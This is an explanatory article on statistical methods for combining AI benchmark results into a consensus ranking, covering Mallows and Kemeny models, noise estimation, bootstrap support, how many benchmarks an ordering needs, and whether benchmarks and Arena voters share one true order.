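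Ties don't always form groups. With scores of 45, 41 and 37 and a rule that gaps below 5 are ties, a ties with b and b ties with c, but a beats c. The ballot could have been abc, acb or bac. The combined probability of these three is (1 + 2φ)/Z if the true order is abc and (1 + φ + φ²)/Z if it is acb. The first is larger, so the ballot is slightly stronger evidence for abc than for acb. A count of reversed pairs is the same for both orders, because both put a above c and the other two pairs are tied.

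Resampling avoids a fixed cutoff. The evaluator draws questions from each benchmark at random, with repetition, ranks the models again and recomputes the consensus, perhaps 1,000 times. If two models are almost tied, each then ranks ahead of the other in about half of the repetitions. Spaanderman and colleagues included their rank aggregation in the resampling for this reason. Because the models answered the same questions, an evaluator who has the individual answers should estimate the error of the difference between two models directly. This error is often smaller than the two separate margins of error suggest, because hard questions lower both scores.

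### Missing scores

Some tests are never run. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort but not at maximum effort, because the testing window was short. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result when GPT-6 Astra came out.

*Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* extends the Mallows model to incomplete ballots. In this selective Mallows model, a ballot has probability φ^d/Z, where d is the number of pairs on the ballot that are reversed relative to the candidate order, and Z depends only on φ and the number of models on the ballot. Z is therefore the same for every candidate order, as it was for complete ballots, so the most likely order is still the one with the fewest disagreements, counted over the pairs each ballot contains.

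In the Mallows model, the chance that a ballot ranks one AI model above another can depend on which other models are on the ballot. With p = 0.6, a three-model ballot has a 66% chance of putting the best model above the worst, but the chance falls to 60% if the ballot leaves out the middle model.

The Mallows model's guarantee requires every pair of AI models to appear together in at least a fraction f of the ballots. The number of ballots that is enough to find the true order with a given reliability is then proportional to 1/f. If the least-tested pair shares a quarter of the benchmarks, the guarantee requires four times as many benchmarks as it would with a complete table. Ranking many models on each ballot can reduce the number of ballots needed, but not the number of comparisons needed for each pair.

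The method behind this guarantee counts, for each model, how many others beat it or tie with it on the ballots they share, then sorts the models by that count. It doesn't need to search through possible orders.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of missing data by deleting up to 95% of the results, and their rankings barely changed. But they deleted results at random, and the selective Mallows model likewise assumes that the choice of models on each ballot doesn't depend on the scores. Developers violate that assumption when they decide what to publish after seeing the scores.

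Suppose B is better than A and leads it on 60% of benchmarks, but A's developer publishes only the results where A leads. The two models appear together on 40% of the benchmarks, and A leads on all of them. The frequency condition holds with f = 0.4, but the consensus is wrong, and adding more benchmarks would make it look more certain.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, which is the result with the Provider Adapter. An October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's results in both setups notes that OpenAI reported no result for GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. The missing score doesn't show that the model did badly, but an evaluator can't treat it like Opus 5's missing score, which resulted from a short testing window. The safest ballots come from organizations that decide which models to test before they see any scores.

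### A worked example with nine benchmarks

Suppose that, after all these decisions, nine benchmarks have ranked four models, A to D, without ties or gaps. Four benchmarks rank them ABCD, two BACD, two ABDC and one DBAC. The first step is to count the votes for each pair of models.

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 3 | +3 |
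| A and C | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| A and D | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| B and C | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| B and D | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| C and D | 6 | 3 | +3 |

An order's total distance is the number of votes against it, summed over all pairs. For ABCD that is 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 8. Counting by ballot gives the same total. The four ABCD ballots are at distance 0, the two BACD and two ABDC ballots are at distance 1 each, and the one DBAC ballot is at distance 4, which gives 0 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 8.

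With four models there are only 24 possible orders, so we can check them all. ABCD has the fewest total disagreements, so it is the only Kemeny order. BACD and ABDC each have 11 because each reverses one of the 6–3 pairs, and BADC has 14 because it reverses both. The other 20 orders have at least 17.

ABCD agrees with all six pairwise majorities, so no other order can have fewer disagreements. A search is needed only when the majorities form a cycle.

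### Searching among more models

Ten models have 3,628,800 possible orders, which a computer can check quickly. Fifteen models have about 1.3 trillion, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Dynamic programming avoids checking most of these orders by solving the problem for small groups of models and then for larger ones. It finds a group's best order by trying each member in last place and adding the votes that put that member above the others to the total for the best order of the rest. For twenty models this takes about ten million steps.

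Integer programming, a general method for optimizing yes-or-no decisions, uses one variable for each pair of models to record which comes first. The total number of disagreements is a weighted sum of these variables. For every three models, one constraint rules out each of the two cycles they could form. Ten models require 45 variables and 240 constraints, and a standard solver then finds the order with the fewest disagreements.

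Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, shrink the problem before the solver starts. If the models split into groups where every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one by majority, every Kemeny order keeps the groups in that sequence. The solver can then order each group separately, so a leaderboard of thirty models that splits into three groups of ten becomes three problems of ten models each.

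Their other technique identifies pairs that must have the same order in every Kemeny ranking. Young's 13 votes, for example, form a cycle in which a beats b 8–5, b beats c 11–2 and c beats a 7–6. If a Kemeny order put b directly above a, swapping them would remove a net three disagreements. If it put c between them, moving a to the top would remove a net three disagreements with b and add one with c. Either way a better order exists, so every Kemeny order must have a above b.

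A similar argument puts b above c, since reversing an 11–2 majority adds more disagreement with the votes than changes to the other pairs could remove. Together these two results give the order abc, even though c beats a 7–6. An earlier version of the technique couldn't settle a and b. It averaged the disagreement added by moving a up (one vote) and by moving b down past c (nine votes), and the average of five exceeds a's margin of three over b. Phung and Hamel instead choose the weights that give the lowest total disagreement. Combined with integer programming and splitting into groups, their method handles up to a thousand candidates.

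No known method is fast for every set of votes, because the general problem is NP-hard. A fast method would give fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. One of them is to reverse as few arrows as possible in a network so that no cycles remain. Votes can encode any such network if each point in it is treated as a model. Each arrow from u to v becomes two ballots. One lists u, v and then the other models, and the second lists the other models in reverse order and then u and v. The two ballots cancel on every pair except u and v, where u gains two votes over v. Once every arrow has its two ballots, the Kemeny order is the one that leaves the fewest arrows pointing backward.

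The Kemeny order is easier to find when the votes come from a Mallows model. Braverman and Mossel (2018), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, prove that in this case, each item's average position across the votes is very probably close to its true position, and the Kemeny order is very probably close to the true order. Their algorithm therefore sorts the items by average position and searches only among small shifts from that order. As the number of votes grows, its running time gets closer to linear in the number of items.

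A search can also end with several equally good orders. Phung and Hamel give an example with eight candidates and four votes, where eight orders tie for the smallest total distance, 35. Their technique settles 24 of the 28 pairs, and the votes split 2–2 on each of the other four. Candidate 3 is in three of these four pairs and can come anywhere from first to fourth. A program that returns only one Kemeny order would show just one of those positions, so a leaderboard publisher should have the program list every tied order.

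## How strongly the votes support each pair of models

Even a list of every tied order doesn't show how strongly the votes support ranking one model above another. In the nine-benchmark example, all nine benchmarks put B above C but only six put A above B, yet the order ABCD looks the same for both pairs. The Mallows model can convert the votes on each pair into odds, but only with an estimate of the dispersion φ.

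### Estimating the noise from the votes

The nine ballots have a total distance of T = 8 from the consensus ABCD, so a ballot reverses 8/9 ≈ 0.89 pairs on average. Random ballots of four models would reverse 3 of the 6 pairs on average. The best estimate of φ is the value at which the Mallows model predicts an average of 8/9, because that value maximizes the probability of the nine ballots, φ^T/Z⁹.

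The prediction is easiest to see by building a Mallows ballot one model at a time, in the true order. The k-th model starts at the bottom of the k − 1 models already on the ballot and jumps over j of them with probability proportional to φ^j. Every jump reverses one pair, so the ballot's distance from the true order is the total number of jumps. The jumps at each step are independent of those at the others, a fact that Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, uses to study how good the estimate is. The average number of jumps by the k-th model is

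(φ + 2φ² + … + (k − 1)φ^(k−1)) / (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(k−1))

Adding these averages for all m models gives

expected distance = mφ/(1 − φ) − [φ/(1 − φ) + 2φ²/(1 − φ²) + … + mφ^m/(1 − φ^m)]

No simple formula gives φ directly, but the expected distance rises steadily with φ, so a computer can quickly find the value that matches the observed 8/9. With four models, that value is about 0.275. The second model then makes 0.216 jumps on average, the third 0.316 and the fourth 0.356, for a total of 0.888. At this φ, a benchmark orders two neighboring models correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ) ≈ 0.78.

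Tied Kemeny orders all have the same total distance, so Phung and Hamel can use any of them to estimate φ. Two signs in their equation are reversed. With four models and φ = 0.275, the printed version gives an average distance of 2.15 instead of 0.89.

The estimated noise φ tends to be too low. Tang proves that the estimate of θ, where φ = exp(−θ), is too high on average for any number of votes. Part of the reason is that the Kemeny order is by definition at least as close to the votes as the true order is, so distances measured from it tend to be too short. With a single benchmark, the Kemeny order is that benchmark's own ballot, so the distance and the estimated noise are both 0.

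The estimate is biased in the same way when two models are equally good. Their true φ is 1, because each vote is equally likely to go either way. With nine votes, the highest possible estimate is 0.8, from a 5–4 split.

*A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) finds a similar problem in a related model, where a judge both scores and ranks the items. In its example with one judge, three items and 48 possible results, every maximum-likelihood estimate is biased.

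Estimating φ is otherwise easier than finding the order. *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the true order is known, the number of votes needed to estimate φ to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the number of models. A ballot of a hundred models contains 99 independent sets of jumps, so one such ballot can give a fair estimate. Adding models to a leaderboard therefore improves the estimate of φ, but it doesn't add any votes on whether A is better than B.

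### Odds for two neighbors in the order

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the votes are under one order than under another. The orders ABCD and BACD differ only in the pair A and B. Moving from ABCD to BACD adds one disagreement for each of the six benchmarks that put A first and removes one for each of the three that put B first. The total distance rises from 8 to 11, so the likelihood ratio is

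(φ⁸/Z⁹) / (φ¹¹/Z⁹) = (1/φ)³

The same cancellation happens for any two neighbors, so

likelihood ratio = (1/φ)^margin

With φ at about 0.275, the margin of 3 for A over B gives odds of about 48 to 1. The odds for C over D are the same. For B over C, the margin of 9 gives odds of about 110,000 to 1.

These odds are slightly biased toward ABCD because they use φ = 0.275, the noise level that fits ABCD best. If BACD were true, the benchmarks would have made 11 errors instead of 8, and the best estimate of φ would be about 0.374. Using the best φ for each order lowers the odds to about 30 to 1. Even that may be far too high, because both calculations assume that every benchmark and every pair of models is equally noisy.

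For a given φ, the odds depend only on the margin, so a 6–3 split and a 53–50 split give the same odds. In practice, the 53–50 split would usually come with a much higher estimate of φ and therefore weaker odds. The table shows the smallest margin that gives odds of at least 20 to 1.

| φ | Chance that a vote orders two neighbors correctly | Margin needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.275 | 0.78 | 3 |
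| 0.43 | 0.70 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 29 |

With φ = 0.8, the odds for the order of two neighboring models would be only about 7 to 1 even if all nine benchmarks agreed, so no pair of neighbors can reach 20 to 1.

A likelihood ratio compares only two orders. In Young's example of 13 votes, the Kemeny order is abc and φ is about 0.62. Model a beats b by 8 votes to 5, so the votes are about 4.2 times as probable under abc as under bac. If those were the only two possible orders, and equally likely beforehand, the probability that a ranks above b would be 81%. But the second most likely order is bca, which also has b above a, so that probability is actually lower.

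### The probability that one model is above another

If all orders are equally likely before the vote, an order's probability after the vote, called its posterior probability, is proportional to φ raised to its total distance from the votes. The probability that A is above B is the sum of these powers of φ over all orders that have A above B, divided by their sum over all orders.

For Young's votes, the probability that model a is above model b is only 62%. The probability that b is above c is 98%, which fits the 11–2 vote. Although c beat a by 7 votes to 6, the probability that a is above c is 75%. The indirect evidence is stronger than the direct vote, because a beat b and b beat c by a wide margin.

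The nine-benchmark example has no cycle, so the other orders matter much less. With φ fixed at 0.275, there is a 98% probability that A is above B and a 96% probability that the whole order ABCD is correct.

Fixing φ treats an estimate from nine ballots as if it were exact. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) instead gives φ a probability distribution and averages over it. If every value of φ between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the vote, larger values, which make the votes less informative, get some weight. The odds for ABCD over BACD then fall to about 25 to 1, the probability that A is above B to 96%, and the probability of the whole order to 92%.

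As Vitelli and colleagues note, the most probable order after the averaging is still the maximum-likelihood one, as long as all orders start out equally likely. In their simulations, which had 20 to 100 voters and used a different distance between rankings, the starting assumption about the noise had almost no effect on the inferred order. That assumption can matter more with only nine benchmarks.

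Adding up every order is easy for ten models but impossible for fifty, so Vitelli and colleagues use a random walk through the orders. At each step, the program proposes moving one model a few places up or down. It tends to accept moves that bring the order closer to the votes, but it sometimes accepts moves that take it further away. In the long run, it visits each order in proportion to its posterior probability, so the share of steps with A above B estimates the probability that A is above B. The same walk can estimate the chance that a model is among the top five, which maximum likelihood alone doesn't provide.

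This approach also lets a reader include what they believed before the vote. Vitelli and colleagues show that a prior belief in the form of a Mallows distribution has the same effect as one extra ballot. If a reader expected the order BACD and trusted that expectation as much as one benchmark, the margin for A over B would fall from 3 to 2, and at φ = 0.275 the odds would fall from 48:1 to about 13:1.

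Statisticians studied such probabilities long before AI leaderboards existed. *Posterior Probabilities for a Consensus Ordering* (Fligner and Verducci, 2025; first published in 1990) treats the consensus order as an unknown quantity in a family of models that includes the Mallows model.

Evaluators of language models now use similar methods. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that gives each model a probability distribution over its success rate, draws a rate for every model many times and ranks the models in each draw. The method scores models by their average rank, but the share of draws in which model A ranks above model B would measure the support for that order. That support applies only to the questions in the test and doesn't show how the two models would compare on another benchmark.

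The Mallows model also cannot represent two models being equally good. It divides all the probability between "A above B" and "B above A", even if neither is better. Two equal models would split nine independent benchmarks 6–3 or more unevenly about half the time, so a high posterior probability that one is better can arise when they are actually tied.

*Bayesian rank clustering* (2025) avoids this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength and calculates its chance of beating another item from the difference in their strengths. This version assigns some prior probability to two items having exactly the same strength, so the votes can provide evidence for a tie, rather than only failing to show which item is stronger.

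### Resampling the benchmarks

An evaluator can resample benchmarks the same way as questions, by repeatedly drawing nine ballots at random from the nine, with replacement, and recomputing the Kemeny order each time. This bootstrap measures support without assuming the Mallows model. It tests whether the order depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not whether it depends on the choice of questions.

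In the example, the answers can be calculated exactly. Each draw has a 1/3 chance of picking a benchmark that puts B above A, and B ends up above A if at least five of the nine draws pick such a benchmark. This happens 14% of the time, so A is above B in 86% of the resampled sets. The full order ABCD appears in only 73% of them.

| Pair | Votes | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability, averaged over φ | Share of bootstrap samples |
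|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 6–3 | 48 | 96% | 86% |
| B above C | 9–0 | 110,000 | 99.9% | 100% |
| C above D | 6–3 | 48 | 96% | 86% |
| Whole order | – | – | 92% | 73% |

The posterior probability of A above B is higher than the bootstrap figure because the Mallows model estimates one noise level from all six pairs. The lopsided votes on the other pairs suggest that the benchmarks rarely rank a pair wrongly, which makes a 6–3 split stronger evidence for A. In the bootstrap, the result for A and B depends almost entirely on their own 6–3 split.

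The posterior probability is the chance that A is truly above B, if the model's assumptions hold, while the bootstrap share measures how often the result would hold under a different draw of similar benchmarks. The bootstrap share can be misleading when there are few votes. If there are only three benchmarks and they agree, every resample gives the same result and the share is 100%, although three votes with φ = 0.8 give odds of only about 2 to 1. The bootstrap also treats the benchmarks as independent draws, so near-duplicates make the result look more stable than it is.

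An evaluator can check the likelihood ratios and posterior probabilities with only a table of pairwise votes and the number of ballots. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues, 2012) shows that the vote shares for every pair of models contain all the information in the ballots about the true order and φ. Bootstrapping the whole order requires the ballots themselves, because the result depends on which benchmarks reverse A and B and which reverse C and D.

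### How many votes a full order needs

The methods so far measure support after the votes are in. Someone planning a leaderboard may also want to know how many benchmarks it would take to get the whole order right. Caragiannis and colleagues give a number of votes that should be enough for m models and a chance of failure ε:

n ≥ ln(m²/ε) / (2(2p − 1)²)

For ten models, p = 0.7 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 23.8, which rounds up to 24 votes. A direct calculation shows that this is too few.

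Under the Mallows model, each vote reverses a given pair of neighbors with probability 0.3. The majority fails to put the better model first if at least 12 of 24 votes reverse the pair. The binomial probability of this is 3.1%, with 2.0% for a tie and 1.1% for a majority for the worse model. The proof behind the formula would put this probability below 0.1%.

A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbors, and the majority must get all nine right. If we treat the pairs as independent and count ties as failures, the chance that at least one pair fails is about 25%. Independence is exact for pairs that don't share a model and close enough for the rest. If the Kemeny rule breaks ties by coin toss, it gets half of the ties right on average, and the chance of failure drops to about 18%. Both rates are well above the intended 5%.

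The error comes from one step in the proof. Caragiannis and colleagues count a vote as +1 if it puts the better model first and −1 if it doesn't, and they use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that the average of these votes falls to zero or below. The inequality depends on the square of the distance between the lowest and highest possible values. That distance is 2, but the proof uses 1. With the correct value, the formula becomes

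n ≥ 2 ln(m²/ε) / (2p − 1)²

This gives four times as many votes, or 95.01 in the example, which rounds up to 96. The correction multiplies every result by the same factor, so it doesn't change the logarithmic growth with the number of models or the comparison between noise levels.

The corrected formula is safe but asks for more votes than necessary. The binomial distribution gives the number that the Kemeny rule actually needs for a 95% chance of getting all ten models in order:

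| Chance that a vote orders two neighbors correctly | Formula as printed | Corrected formula | Votes the Kemeny rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | 43 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 96 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 381 | about 160 |

If benchmarks are independent Mallows votes with p = 0.7, the Kemeny rule needs 37 of them to find the full order of ten models 95% of the time, and no rule can do it with fewer. Ordering one pair of neighboring models correctly 95% of the time takes about 15 benchmarks.

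Tang's results show that extra votes reduce errors slowly. When there are many votes, each additional one multiplies the chance of putting two neighboring models in the wrong order by about 2√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 0.92 at p = 0.7, so a vote from one more benchmark removes about 8% of the remaining risk. At p = 0.6, it removes only 2%. Tang also gives an upper limit on the chance of getting any part of the order wrong, but it is looser than the corrected formula, falling below 5% only after 231 votes at p = 0.7.

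Repeating the same tests is cheaper than finding new ones, but it only makes each benchmark's own ranking more reliable. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) simulates language models as biased coins and estimates how often repeated trials put two closely matched models in the right order. The estimates were 94.7% and 96.9% at two of the trial counts it examines. If a benchmark favors the weaker model for reasons other than chance, more trials make it more likely to vote for that model.

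Most leaderboards have far fewer than 37 benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis index has eleven components. If each were an independent vote with p = 0.7, the Kemeny order of ten models would be entirely right a little less than half the time. The majority of the eleven votes would put neighboring models in the wrong order about 8% of the time, but models two places apart only about 1% of the time. Eleven benchmarks can therefore be enough to rank the first model above the third with confidence, even when they can't reliably separate the first from the second.

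## Whether the benchmarks share one true order

The Mallows model assumes that every benchmark is a noisy reading of the same true order. In the nine-benchmark example, where A beat B by 6 votes to 3, it treats the three dissenting results as errors and gives odds of 48 to 1 in favor of A. Now suppose that the six benchmarks favoring A test coding, the other three test translation, and A is better at coding while B is better at translation. Then all nine results are correct. If an evaluator adds four more translation benchmarks, A's 6–3 majority becomes a 7–6 majority for B, although neither A nor B has changed. In this case, the order of A and B depends only on the mix of tests, and the 48-to-1 odds don't describe any fact about A and B.

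If the benchmarks share one true order and differ only through random error, then at φ = 0.275 a tenth benchmark has a 78% chance of ranking A above its neighbor B, whatever the benchmark's subject. But if they differ because the models have different strengths, and B is the better translator, a tenth benchmark on translation will almost certainly rank B above A. An evaluator can therefore test for a single true order by checking whether a benchmark's subject helps to predict its ranking.

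### Accuracy against speed

The formal logic cycle from HELM MMLU is one of many. Gordienko and colleagues searched six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, and found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models, so this figure shows that cycles are easy to find but doesn't measure how often an evaluator would run into one.

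Their wider test combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, drawn from four versions of accuracy and two measures of efficiency. Across these 3,486 settings and 57 subjects, the majorities formed a consistent order 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

Gordienko and colleagues also tested for single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that each metric has one favorite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, this guarantees that majorities contain no cycle. It held on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings. The type of metric made a large difference, as the results for sets of three metrics show:

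| Metrics used as voters | Single-peaked rankings | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics agree largely because they all compare the model's answer with the correct one and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow.

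Rankings can be single-peaked without sharing a true order, as the subject Human Aging shows. GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate of three models at 85.7%, ahead of GPT-4-0613 at 83.4% and GPT-3.5 at 76.2%. GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest answers. The rankings are single-peaked when the models are arranged in the order GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, and the majorities put GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 last. The Kemeny order therefore puts the most accurate model last, so it can't be used to estimate which model knows most about aging.

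The Mallows model can only represent such a trade-off as noise. Fitting it to the three formal logic ballots gives φ ≈ 0.83, which would mean a metric orders two neighboring models correctly only 55% of the time. Running time and output length are easy to measure, so the real error is probably much smaller, though not zero. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the exam questions, the full majority order stayed the same in 75.6% of samples on average.

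### Voters in 116 languages

Human voters can also disagree for lasting reasons. Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They argue that the single ranking hides groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

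The paper's first piece of evidence is that most decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with a vote for the other model in the same pair. The abstract gives the share as nearly two thirds and the introduction as 72%. If two thirds of the votes cancel, the typical pair splits about 2 to 1. Random error around one true order can easily produce this. In a Mallows model with p = 0.6, neighbors in the order split 60–40, so 80% of the votes on that pair cancel. We therefore can't tell from cancellation whether the votes come from conflicting groups or noisy individuals.

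The second piece of evidence is how close the models are. In May 2026, the first 50 models on Arena's own list were within 50 Elo points of each other. Moondra and colleagues calculate that the top model would beat the fiftieth in at most 53% of votes and call the 50 models statistically indistinguishable. They convert Elo points to win rates using powers of e, but the formula they state for the Elo scale uses powers of 10, which gives 57%. Either way, a single vote is close to a coin toss, but enough votes can still establish a small lead. Even at 53%, about 750 direct votes between two models would put the better one ahead with 95% probability.

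The evidence on language is more relevant to whether there is one true order. Grok-4 is among the top five in the global ranking but falls to 52nd, last place, when counting only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. Rankings fitted to one language or language family predicted the votes in that group much better than the global ranking did. Grouping votes by task, such as coding or creative writing, made little difference.

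Part of the language effect may come from sparse data. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, but 52 models make 1,326 pairs, so a group that small leaves most pairs without a direct comparison. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that sparse votes allow extreme Bradley–Terry scores in Arena's smaller languages. One of its methods had average errors of 355 Elo points in Persian and 334 in Italian. Extreme scores look like strong agreement within a language, especially if the ranking is tested on the same votes used to fit it, as in Moondra and colleagues' study. Random groups of votes showed less agreement than language groups, but this rules out sparse data as the cause only if the random groups were equally small.

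Moondra and colleagues also looked for a small set of rankings that together describe most voters. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. They take this as a sign that most voters belong to one of five preference clusters. But high coverage is weak evidence of five real groups, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings covers it. Five unrelated rankings that all made confident predictions would each get about half of the votes right, and at least one of them would be right on about 31 out of 32 votes, or 97%.

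The dataset doesn't identify the voters, so nobody can check whether the same person would vote the same way twice. A fairer test of the language effect would be to fit each language's ranking to half of its votes and use that ranking to predict the other half.

### Groups whom a single list fails

Even a perfect record of every pairwise vote can't show whether the voters share one order. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two populations ranking six models. In the first, 60% of people have the order abcdef and the other 40% have the reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different order: abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda and acdfeb. In both populations, people split 60–40 on every pair of models in favor of the one that comes first in the alphabet, so the Kemeny order and the Bradley–Terry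 order are abcdef for both.

If everyone tries the top three models, 40% of people in the first population see only the three models they like least, while everyone in the second finds their favorite among a, b and c.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure this failure with a condition called local stability. A list's top k models are locally stable if, for each model outside them, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, more than the one third allowed.

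They then simulated Arena users with 20 Mallows models, one for each of the largest prompt categories. Each Mallows model was centered on its category's Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 AI models and weighted by the category's share of the votes. Arena's ranking method failed the condition for the top four and top five at φ = 0.1, and for the top five at φ = 0.5. At φ = 0.9, individual users differed so much that no large group was left out. The paper's own algorithms met the condition at every list length and noise level.

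The published category rankings explain the failure. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the two largest categories, which together hold about 30% of the simulated users, but sixth in the overall list. At φ = 0.1, about 90% of these users keep it as their favorite, or 27% of all simulated users. This exceeds the limits of 25% for a top four and 20% for a top five. The finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on the overall list, so these users would have found a close relative of their favorite there. The simulation also assumes that tastes cluster by prompt category, but Moondra and colleagues found that grouping the real votes by task explained little.

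### The case for a single dimension

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks largely measure one thing. Gordienko and colleagues cite Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) and Hardt (2025) as finding that benchmark results often vary along only a few dimensions, and sometimes along nearly one. If so, a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, and there is a real shared order for a consensus to estimate. The high rate of consistent majorities on HELM MMLU fits this view.

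A single dimension doesn't always mean a single true order, though. Larger models, for example, are usually more accurate but slower, so ranking by accuracy and ranking by speed tend to give opposite orders. A single dimension supports the Mallows model only if models toward the same end of it do better on all the benchmarks.

One dimension can explain nearly all the variation in benchmark scores without determining the order of close rivals. Suppose that models' general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each model's ability in a given domain departs from its general ability by a standard deviation of 2 points. General ability then explains 96% of the variation in domain scores. Two models that are 10 points apart in general ability almost never change places from one domain to another, but two that are 2 points apart do so in 24% of domains. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable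 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's full index but trails it by three on software engineering, which is the kind of reversal to expect.

The evidence for one dimension therefore gives good support to a consensus order across widely spaced models, but much less to the order of the top two or three.

### Checking the spread of the ballots

An evaluator can test the assumption of one true order on the ballots themselves. The average distance from the Kemeny order is no help, because φ is chosen to match it. The Mallows model also predicts how much the distances vary around that average, and this prediction can fail. The jumps in the model-by-model construction of a ballot are independent, so their variances add up:

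variance of the distance = mφ/(1 − φ)² − [φ/(1 − φ)² + 4φ²/(1 − φ²)² + … + m²φ^m/(1 − φ^m)²]

In both populations from Haghtalab and colleagues, the average distance from abcdef, the supposed true order, is 6 of the 15 pairs, which gives φ ≈ 0.81. The Mallows model then predicts that the distances have a standard deviation of 2.6. The actual standard deviation is 7.3 in the first population, because every ballot is at distance 0 or 15, and 1.5 in the second, because most ballots are at distances close to 6 and very few are near abcdef. Neither population fits the model, although their pairwise votes look the same.

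This check needs the ballots. Pairwise vote shares contain all the information the Mallows model uses to estimate the order and φ, but not enough to test the model itself.

In the nine-benchmark example, four ballots match ABCD, four are at distance 1, and one, DBAC, is at distance 4. Because of the DBAC ballot, the standard deviation of these distances is 1.20, above the 0.96 the model predicts. At φ = 0.275, a ballot has only a 1.4% chance of being at distance 4 or more, but the chance of at least one among nine ballots is 12%, so a single odd benchmark is no reason to give up on a shared order.

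Too much spread can also mean that some benchmarks are noisier than others. One way to distinguish this from a second true order is to check which pairs the dissenting ballots reverse. Benchmarks that follow a second true order reverse the same pairs as one another, while a benchmark that ranks at random reverses half of the pairs on average, and a different half each time.

### Looking for groups of benchmarks

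If the evaluator has sorted the benchmarks by subject, a permutation test can show whether the subjects matter. Suppose the three benchmarks that put B above A are the translation tests. A translation ballot and a coding ballot then differ on 2.1 pairs on average, while two ballots from the same subject differ on 0.8. Only two of the 84 ways to choose three benchmarks out of nine produce a gap this large, so a random grouping would have a 2.4% chance of producing one. This figure is valid only if the evaluator fixed the subjects before looking at the ballots, because anyone who searches the ballots for benchmarks that favor B will find such a group whether or not subject matters.

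*Beyond Kemeny Medians* describes a method that finds groups without subject labels. It divides the ballots by which of two models they rank higher, choosing the pair of models that leaves the ballots within each group most alike. It can then divide each group again. The result, a consensus ranking distribution, lists several Kemeny orders with the share of ballots behind each.

In both of the 60–40 populations, two ballots drawn at random differ on 7.2 pairs on average. Splitting the ballots into two groups reduces the average within groups to 0 in the first population, where the split separates the two camps exactly, but only to about 4.5 in the second. Splitting never increases the differences within groups, so some reduction is guaranteed even when there is only one true order. The paper therefore adds a penalty for each extra group. In its simulations, the gains leveled off at the true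 number of groups, but these simulations used 50 items and well-separated Mallows groups, a much easier case than a few dozen overlapping benchmarks.

A mixture of Mallows models does something similar while allowing for noise within each group. With two groups, it gives a ballot the probability

w × φ₁^d₁/Z₁ + (1 − w) × φ₂^d₂/Z₂

where w is the first group's share of the ballots, d₁ and d₂ are the ballot's distances from the two central orders, and each group has its own φ and Z. A program can fit the mixture by alternating between two steps. It estimates how likely each ballot is to belong to each group, and then it recomputes each group's Kemeny order and φ with the ballots weighted accordingly.

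### Predicting a benchmark that the model has not seen

A mixture has more parameters than a single Mallows model, so it always fits the ballots at least as well. A fair comparison tests both models on ballots not used to fit them. The evaluator leaves out one benchmark, fits both models to the rest, records the probability each gives to the missing ballot, and repeats this for every benchmark. The model with the higher product of these probabilities is better.

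Suppose ten benchmarks match the first population, six with the order abcdef and four with the reverse. If the evaluator leaves out one of the six and fits each model to the other nine, a single Mallows model gives the omitted ballot a probability of about 0.3%. A mixture of the two orders gives it about 56%, because five of the nine remaining ballots have the same order. In practice, the fit should keep φ slightly above 0 in each group, since φ = 0 would give any other order zero probability.

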